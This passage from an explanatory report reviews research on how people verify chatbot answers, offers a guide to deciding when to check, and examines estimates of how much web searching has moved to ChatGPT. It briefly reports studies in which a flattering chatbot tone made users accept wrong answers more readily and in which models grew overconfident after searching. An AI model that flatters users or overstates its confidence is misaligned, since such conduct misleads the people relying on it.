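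Checking was mostly a habit. Of the 199 people, 82 visited at least one non-AI website for every question, 63 did so for none, and the other 54 did so for only some. Whether the chatbot was right made no measurable difference to whether people checked. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere.

People who did check rarely used the chatbot's own links, which made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they opened. They found nearly all the others another way, such as through their own searches. Click rates on citations therefore miss a lot of checking, because they don't count people who read an answer and then look it up separately.

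Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted other AI tools more tended to be more accurate, while opening more non-AI websites didn't predict better answers. They suggest asking a second AI tool as an efficient way to check an answer. Their evidence for this is fairly weak, because people were no more likely to get a question right when they used other AI tools more than they usually did. The difference in accuracy may instead come from the kind of person who uses several tools.

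The questions were also unusually hard to check on the web. The researchers chose them because sources conflicted, and took the wrong options from misleading search results. One question asked which non-primate animal was first shown to recognise itself in a mirror. The answer is the bottlenose dolphin, in a 2001 study, but many pages credit the Asian elephant, the subject of a more famous 2006 study. Someone who found one of those pages would have thought it confirmed the chatbot's wrong answer.

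The chatbot's tone mattered too. About half of the participants had a version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. These participants were more likely than the others to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong, though only seven of the 199 people mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided what to trust.

People who thought a question was too difficult for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. People willing to install tracking software for a study may not be typical, so the split between those who always check and those who never do could differ in the wider population.

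### Warnings about doubtful answers

If people can't tell which answers to check, the chatbot could mark the doubtful ones. Spatharioti and colleagues tried this in a second experiment with 120 people, using the older GPT-3. They highlighted in red any measurement to which the model had assigned a probability of 50% or less, and in one version they also highlighted the others in green.

On the task designed to mislead, 26% of people chose the right car with no highlighting, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours. The highlights worked because they prompted people to ask again. But the researchers had given the tool the correct measurements for every query except the first in that task, so the warning marked a real error and asking again usually fixed it. Warnings in real use would be less dependable, especially since models became overconfident after searching in Kale's tests.

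Warren and colleagues found much smaller effects in an experiment with 5,151 Americans. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol. Some of the answers were wrong, such as one that gave labetalol's starting dose as 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

People rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63, so they could barely tell the two apart. Among those who saw some indication of the chatbot's confidence, answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so the label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct.

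The two experiments measured different things, which may explain the contrast. The red highlight marked one number, and people could act on it. The label under the screenshot applied to the whole answer, and people could only rate what they saw.

Confidence labels can also mislead. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, eight chatbot users interpreted "confidence" in several ways, including as the chance that the answer was right and as how closely it matched its source. One person thought that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so there was no need to verify it. Users should take "low confidence" as a reason to check an answer, but they should not take "high confidence" as evidence that it has already been checked.

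### The case for checking less

Most answers to ordinary questions are right, and checking them all would waste the time a chatbot saves. Several comparisons support this. In one, by Kaiser, Kaiser and colleagues (*A New Era of Online Search?*, 2025), people used either ChatGPT or Google to choose the best of several options. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, the ChatGPT users visited fewer websites and did no worse.

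In *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems*, Liang and colleagues compared Bing Chat with ordinary Bing on 24 tasks. People needed less time and fewer clicks with Bing Chat. They also felt more successful with it, but were only as successful as with ordinary Bing. In *From Search to Dialogue*, a randomised experiment with 120 people, participants preferred ChatGPT to Google for learning tasks.

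Satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, as the 4Runner task showed. Satisfaction also depends on the task, since people were less satisfied when an experiment sent all their Google searches to AI Mode. But several studies have found that people finish routine tasks faster with a chatbot and are no less accurate, and there is little reason to doubt this.

Users don't know in advance which tasks are routine. Suppose that 5 out of 100 car comparisons are like the 4Runner one. At the times and accuracy rates from the first SUV experiment, using the language model would save 180 minutes over the 100 tasks. It would also cause about 2.3 extra wrong decisions (5 × 0.46), assuming the model and web search are equally accurate on the other 95. One extra mistake for every 78 minutes saved is acceptable when choosing a film but not when buying a van.

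The trade-off may be worse for harder subjects. Yazan and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked less and did worse than people without it.

### How much checking an answer needs

Checking is worthwhile when the expected saving is greater than the effort. The expected saving is the chance that the answer is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the check would reveal the mistake and by the cost of the mistake. For a check that takes two minutes and catches 80% of errors, the break-even points are:

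| Chance that the answer is wrong | Check if a mistake would cost more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 250 minutes |
| 5% | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 12.5 minutes |

It is often easy to judge how serious a mistake would be, even though the chance of one is usually a guess. The seriousness also varies far more than the time needed to check. It is best to judge it before reading the answer, because people are bad at spotting wrong answers by how they sound.

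| If the answer is wrong | Example | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing much happens | Film trivia | None |
| The user loses a little time or money | How often to water a snake plant | Open the source for the main claim |
| The user loses a lot, or can't undo the mistake | The cargo space of a van they plan to buy | Read the manufacturer's specifications and find a second source |
| Someone could be hurt | The dose of a medicine | Follow the prescription and ask a pharmacist or doctor |

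For the two middle rows, the check itself takes a few steps:

1. **Choose the claim that matters.** An answer about a van may contain a dozen facts, but the decision may depend on one measurement.
2. **Open the source.** If the claim has no link, ask the chatbot for one or search for the fact. A link that doesn't open, or leads only to a homepage, doesn't support anything.
3. **Find the exact passage.** The browser's "find" command can locate a name or number on a long page. Then compare the details, such as the date, the unit and any conditions. A cargo figure with the seats up is no use to someone who will fold them down. In one of the 2023 answers, a chatbot credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet, but the NASA page it cited was about the telescope confirming its first exoplanet.
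4. **Look for a second source independently.** Search for "4Runner cargo space seats folded" without including the chatbot's figure, because a search for a particular answer tends to find pages that repeat it. Asking the chatbot for evidence can help, but it may return to the same page.
5. **Leave the claim unconfirmed if the sources are missing or disagree.** It may still be true, but an expensive decision shouldn't depend on it. For the van, the user could take a tape measure to the dealer.

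## Measuring how much searching has moved to chatbots

Estimates of ChatGPT's search volume range from about 4% to 20% of Google's, mainly because people count different things. Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how much cargo fits in a van and then checks the figure on Google. OpenAI may count the ChatGPT question as a search, Google will certainly count the check as one, and a survey would list the person as a user of both.

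Those estimates all compare totals, so they can show how big ChatGPT has become but not whether anyone searches less because of it. Someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions a day may have given up ten Google searches, or may be asking things they would never have looked up. To tell the difference, researchers have to follow the same people before and after they start using a chatbot.

### How many ChatGPT requests are searches

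People also use ChatGPT to write emails, fix code and talk through decisions. In a 2025 working paper, OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard analysed 1.5 million conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Tech Digest reports that people sought information in 24% of conversations in July 2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Information seeking, practical guidance and writing together made up 77% of use.

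The 24% figure probably understates what ChatGPT could take from Google. For example, a question about how to bleed a radiator could count as practical guidance, though many people would once have typed it into a search engine.

*ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, by Stox at the search-marketing company Ahrefs, used a broader definition. Google had announced more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 13.7 billion a day. OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT in July 2025 was about 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is 18% of Google's number. Stox estimated that 65% of those prompts were things people had traditionally taken to Google, including translations, calculations and coding problems. That leaves 1.625 billion prompts a day, or 12% of Google's number.

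| What counts as a search in ChatGPT | Share of prompts | Prompts a day | Compared with Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt | 100% | 2.5 billion | 18% |
| Anything people used to take to Google (Stox's estimate) | 65% | 1.625 billion | 12% |
| Asking for information or advice (OpenAI's study) | 51.6% | 1.29 billion | 9.4% |
| Looking up information (OpenAI's study) | 24% | 0.6 billion | 4.4% |

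The definition also determines whether ChatGPT has overtaken Bing, which handles an estimated 1.2 billion searches a day. ChatGPT is well ahead by Stox's definition and narrowly ahead if all requests for information or advice count, but it has half of Bing's volume if only lookups count.

The 65% is one person's judgement, based on the examples in OpenAI's study and on Ahrefs' data about what people search for. Google's "more than 5 trillion" is a minimum, so all four percentages may be slightly too high. They also count only ChatGPT, whose share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76% to about 53% in roughly a year, according to Similarweb's *Is AI Replacing Search?*, so they miss a growing share of what people ask chatbots.

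A chatbot prompt isn't equivalent to a web search, either. In the SUV experiment described earlier, people needed an average of 1.9 queries per task with a language model and 2.5 with a search engine. If that held everywhere, chatbot prompts equal in number to 12% of Google's searches would complete as many tasks as nearly 16% of those searches. But someone who keeps asking a chatbot follow-up questions could easily need more prompts than searches.

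Surveys avoid this problem by counting people. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and 49% had ever used a chatbot, Search Engine Journal reports. 42% had used one to find information, or about six in seven of those who had tried a chatbot. Lookups can still be only a quarter of ChatGPT's use, because the survey counts someone who looks up one fact a month the same as someone who looks up 50 a day. More people, 60%, read the AI summaries above search results, so many Americans may see machine-written answers mostly in a search engine.

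European regulators now treat ChatGPT as a search engine too. Shi and colleagues note that the European Commission designated it a "very large" search engine on 31 August 2026 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That category requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so the designation confirms that ChatGPT has many users there, but not that they have stopped using Google.

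### OpenAI's claim to one-fifth of Google's volume

The highest recent figure comes from OpenAI itself. At a dinner in New York on 2 November 2026, Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that its volume of "search-like queries" had reached about one-fifth of Google's. (That would be one-sixth of the two companies' combined total.)

*ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that Fry defined a search as "Every time you ask a question and go search the web". *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Fry defined it as more or less anything that people would once have taken to a traditional search engine.

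These definitions cover different requests. A request to translate "good morning" into Spanish fits only the second, because ChatGPT can answer it without searching. A request to draft a cover letter fits only the first, if ChatGPT looks up the company while writing it. Shi and colleagues cite a report in The Verge that OpenAI doesn't count requests ChatGPT answers without searching, such as defining a term, so the first definition seems to be OpenAI's official one.

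Under that definition, the count depends partly on how OpenAI designs its models. If a new model searches the web more readily, the count rises even if people ask the same questions. The models in Kale's tests searched on about four in five questions that they could in principle have answered from memory.

Fry also didn't give a figure for Google's volume, a period or a region, so nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the calculation, but the 2025 numbers allow a rough check. In July 2025, 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week, or roughly 26 each. At that rate, the 1.2 billion weekly users Fry reported in November would send about 4.4 billion messages a day. A fifth of 13.7 billion is 2.7 billion, so about 62% of all ChatGPT messages would have to count as searches.

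That is close to Stox's 65%, so the claim is quite plausible if OpenAI counted everything people used to google. It is harder to believe if OpenAI counted only requests that triggered a web search. Similarweb found a link to an outside source in 6.8% of ChatGPT's American answers in May. A web search doesn't always leave a visible link, and ChatGPT moved to a new model in October, but the gap between 6.8% and 62% is very wide. OpenAI may also have used a lower figure for Google, or each person may now send more messages.

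Ehsan contrasts Fry's claim with two lower outside estimates, 12% from Stox and 7.5% from the search-marketing company seoClarity. Stox's estimate can't refute the claim because it uses prompt counts from July 2025, and ChatGPT's weekly users have increased by about 70% since then. Ehsan cites seoClarity's estimate secondhand.

### Why Google's searches can grow at the same time

Schwartz found the one-fifth claim surprising because Google was reporting record search volumes. On 28 October, five days before the dinner, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, announced that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years, and he credited the company's investments in AI (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) covers the results).

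Pichai's claim is as hard to check as Fry's. Abu-Fadel (2026) points out in *Google Search query growth hits five-year high* that Alphabet disclosed no growth rate, total number of searches or breakdown by AI feature.

Both claims can still be true, because the number of questions people ask isn't fixed. Suppose people made 100 searches on Google and 10 in ChatGPT last year, and 110 and 22 this year. Google's searches have grown by 10%, and ChatGPT has reached one-fifth of Google's volume. Google's share of the total has fallen from 91% to 83%, but this could have happened without anyone replacing a Google search with ChatGPT.

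The growth counts against a forecast by the research firm Gartner, quoted by Similarweb, that traditional search volume would drop 25% by 2026. Gartner could reply that Google's count now includes searches that aren't traditional.

AI Mode is the main example. According to Search Engine Journal, Google had told investors a year earlier that AI Mode was already adding to its total queries. AI Mode encourages follow-up questions, and if each one counts as a query, someone who once searched for "best tent" and read three pages may now produce four queries for the same purchase. AI Mode can also reduce the count, because its queries are about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, and one long question can replace several short ones.

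Revenue is inconclusive evidence of how much searching has moved to chatbots. Alphabet's revenue from search and related products grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third, so revenue growth slowed while query growth sped up. Ehsan reports that Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, blamed part of the slowdown on AI Mode, which earns less from each query. Still, 12% growth is hard to reconcile with people leaving Google in large numbers.

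### Searches that stay with Google but leave the results page

People who search in AI Mode are using a chatbot, but they are still using Google. *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews* (Goodwin, 2026) reports that AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of the searches in Similarweb's data in October 2026. The average number of prompts per session had more than doubled since January.

In March, before the researchers intervened, participants in the AI Mode experiment used AI Mode for only 0.6% of their searches. The two figures come from different groups of people, so they don't establish a trend, but use has probably grown a lot since then. Some of that growth reflects Google's design more than people's preferences, since Google now opens some AI Overviews straight into AI Mode.

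Adding AI Mode's share to ChatGPT's gives a rough estimate of how many searches go to a conversational tool. If Fry is right, there are 20 ChatGPT searches for every 100 on Google, and about 7 of those 100 Google searches are in AI Mode. That makes 27 out of 120, or 22%. With Stox's 12% in place of Fry's 20%, it is 19 out of 112, or 17%. These estimates combine figures from different sources and dates, and they omit Gemini's own app, Claude and other chatbots, so the true share may well be higher. On these figures, roughly four in five searches still go to an ordinary results page, often with an AI summary at the top.

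### Why a 95% overlap proves little

Similarweb reports that 95% of ChatGPT users also used Google in September 2025, and that the share was the same in May 2026. Over the year to May, visits to generative AI sites rose by 70%. Similarweb argues that the overlap would have fallen if people were replacing search with AI, and concludes that they are adding AI to their existing habits.

A high overlap between ChatGPT and Google users is evidence against replacement only if replacing search means giving it up completely. Anyone who makes a single Google search in a month counts as a Google user. If 950 of 1,000 ChatGPT users also use Google, and each of them cuts their Google searches from 100 a month to 40, Google loses 60% of their searches but the overlap remains 95%.

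We would also expect a high overlap if the two habits were unrelated. Most people who use the web use Google, so nearly any group of internet users will consist mostly of Google users. For example, most people who read recipes or check the weather online probably use Google too.

Similarweb acknowledges that the overlap can't show whether someone sends a growing share of certain questions to ChatGPT. Its data also leave out AI in desktop apps, in features inside other apps and in software that connects to a model directly, where the company thinks AI is most likely to replace search. The 95% overlap is good evidence that few ChatGPT users have abandoned Google altogether, but people were always more likely to move only some of their searches, since those who ask ChatGPT for explanations still need a quick way to reach sites such as their bank's.

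### Following the same households

The most detailed evidence on whether people search less comes from Shi, Gu and Zhu of Bocconi University. The version of their paper dated 12 November 2026 uses records from Comscore, a company that measures web use, for American home computers from October 2024 to July 2025. The records contain the address and time of each page a household opened, but not what anyone asked ChatGPT. To analyze searching, the researchers kept the 45,386 households that opened at least four web pages every month.

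The period suits the question because OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT in three steps. Paying subscribers got it on 31 October 2024, free users with an account on 16 December, and people without an account on 5 February 2025.

ChatGPT was a small part of these households' browsing. The full data contain 61.7 million Google queries and 409,133 ChatGPT sessions, or one session for every 151 queries. A session is a whole conversation, and a new one starts after a gap of more than an hour. Even at ten prompts per session, ChatGPT would have had less than 7% of Google's volume, compared with 18% from the companies' totals. The records exclude phones, where many people use ChatGPT, and begin when ChatGPT was much smaller.

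The referral rates mentioned earlier, 5.4% for ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% for Google queries, come from these records. The gap between them was 29 percentage points when the researchers compared the two tools within the same household and adjusted for the week. Over the ten months, 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT never followed a recorded link from it to another site, compared with 9.6% of those that used Google.

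This is strong evidence that ChatGPT sends websites fewer visitors, but weaker evidence that it answers questions that would otherwise need a visit, because many sessions were not lookups. If only 24% of sessions sought information, as in OpenAI's study, and all the referrals came from those, about 22% of ChatGPT lookups would have led to a website, which would close most of the gap. Shi and colleagues tried to account for different tasks by comparing sessions with similar browsing around them, such as visits to reference sites, and the gap hardly changed. However, the other sites someone had open are only a loose clue to what they were asking.

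### After a household starts using ChatGPT

Shi and colleagues then looked at whether households searched less after adopting ChatGPT. They counted a household as an adopter if it used ChatGPT for at least three weeks in a row, and dated adoption from the first of those weeks. This excluded people who tried it once and left 1,008 households.

The study compared each group of chatbot adopters with households that would adopt later but had not yet done so. These future adopters are more like the adopters than households that never adopt, which may differ in age, occupation or other ways. Before adoption, the households averaged 35.3 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo.

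| Weeks since adoption | Change in searches per week | Compared with the average before adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +8.8 | +25% |
| 4–19 | −5.7 | −16% |
| 20–30 | −13.8 | −39% |

A fall of 39% is large, though the margin of error ranges from about 13% to 65%. The late estimates also rest on the least data. The comparison group is households that haven't adopted chatbots yet, so it shrinks every week, and households that adopted in the spring weren't followed for long enough to give a separate long-run estimate.

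ChatGPT may not have caused the fall in searches, because households choose when to adopt it. Someone who starts looking for a job may take up ChatGPT and search more in the same week, then do less of both once they find work. This would explain the early rise, but it less easily explains a later drop below the starting level, unless the job hunt had already increased searches before adoption. The researchers found no sign of such an increase.

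They also checked whether ChatGPT's web search feature made a difference. Households that adopted on or after 5 February 2025 could use it from the start without an account, while many earlier adopters could not. In weeks 4 to 19, weekly searches fell by 14.8 among the 642 later adopters and by only 0.5 among the 366 earlier ones. In weeks 20 to 30, the fall among earlier adopters reached 13.7.

That timing fits the idea that a chatbot replaces more searches once it can read the web. But a statistical test suggested that the two groups were already diverging before adoption. The researchers also chose their method for this comparison after trying alternatives, and they call the result exploratory.

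### When ChatGPT Search opened to everyone

The second part of the study avoids the problem of households choosing the timing themselves, because OpenAI set the date. On 5 February 2025, it made web search available to people using ChatGPT without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT this way with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT, and so already used a chatbot but did not gain ChatGPT's search feature. They followed both groups for 18 weeks before the change and 25 weeks starting from it.

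They also split the households into light and heavy searchers, divided at 18.5 searches a week. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% intervals.

| Households | Change in ChatGPT sessions per week | Change in searches per week |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.12 | 0.0 (−3.7 to +3.7) |
| Light searchers | +0.11 | −3.7 (−6.4 to −1.1) |
| Heavy searchers | +0.13 | +2.9 (−3.4 to +9.2) |

Overall, people used ChatGPT a little more, and the researchers detected no change in ordinary searching, though the interval is wide enough to include a moderate rise or fall. Among light searchers, searches dropped by 35.8% of their earlier average, and the difference between light and heavy searchers was larger than chance would usually produce (*p* = 0.038).

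The true effect is probably smaller than 35.8%. Light searchers made 3.7 fewer searches a week but had only 0.11 more ChatGPT sessions. That is about 34 fewer searches for each extra session, far more than an ordinary conversation would replace. Some of the fall could come from sessions these households would have had anyway, since ChatGPT could now look things up in those too. They may also have used ChatGPT more on their phones, which the records don't cover. But the mismatch is so large that these explanations probably don't account for all of it.

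Shi and colleagues suggest that light searchers cut back more because of what they search for. Before the change, a larger share of their clicks from search engines went to online tools, such as Microsoft Math Solver, and a smaller share went to social media, which a written answer can't replace as easily. Across all the households, search-engine clicks to tool sites fell by about 46% after the change and those to brands' own sites by about 27%, while those to social media didn't clearly rise or fall.

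The two falls are only weakly significant, though, and they are smaller and no longer distinguishable from zero under the researchers' alternative method.

### Where the 9.4% figure came from

Many people know this study for a different result, from an earlier draft that *ChatGPT Access Tied To 9% Drop In Traditional Search* (Southern, 2026) covered in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's later account, that draft found that households with access to ChatGPT Search made 3.14 fewer searches a week, a drop of 9.4% from their earlier average of 33.5. The drop reached 17% after 20 weeks.

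The draft compared households that gained access with similar households that had used neither ChatGPT nor Claude. But chatbot users and non-users may have been changing their habits for unrelated reasons. One sign of this is that the average fall was only 4.9% when the researchers compared ChatGPT users who gained web search in December with those who had to wait until February.

The November version compares ChatGPT users with Gemini users and finds no overall change. The estimate went from 9.4% to 4.9% to about zero as the comparison groups became more alike. The samples also differ, so the later estimates don't prove that the first was wrong, but the 9.4% result no longer appears in the paper's main findings.

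### Two other studies of people who took up chatbots

According to Shi and colleagues, Padilla and colleagues (2026) found that households that started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023 gradually searched less. ChatGPT Search did not exist yet, so it can't explain the decline. Chatbots may have replaced some searches by answering almost entirely from what the model learned in training, which is plausible for settled facts and for help with writing or code.

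Samira Gholami and colleagues (2026) studied 4,394 desktop users who started using a chatbot between August 2023 and January 2024, and reached a different conclusion. After they started, the users visited more websites each week. Their searches rose for a while and then declined, but Search Engine Journal reports that the researchers consider the search estimates noisy and don't claim a lasting reduction.

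In separate data from 308 American Chrome users in 2025, Gholami and colleagues found that browsing sessions with both a chatbot and a search engine lasted longer and included more sites, while sessions with only a chatbot were shorter and included fewer. This could mean that chatbots give people new things to search for, but it could equally mean that people use both tools for their biggest questions.

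Shi and colleagues found that the same households searched more in the first month and less after that, which fits both of the seemingly contradictory studies by Padilla and Gholami. A study that follows people for only a few weeks could therefore conclude that chatbots increase searching.

Neither Gholami's main study nor the Bocconi one covers phone use. If a household installed the ChatGPT app and moved its Google searches to the phone in the same month, it would appear in both studies to be searching less.
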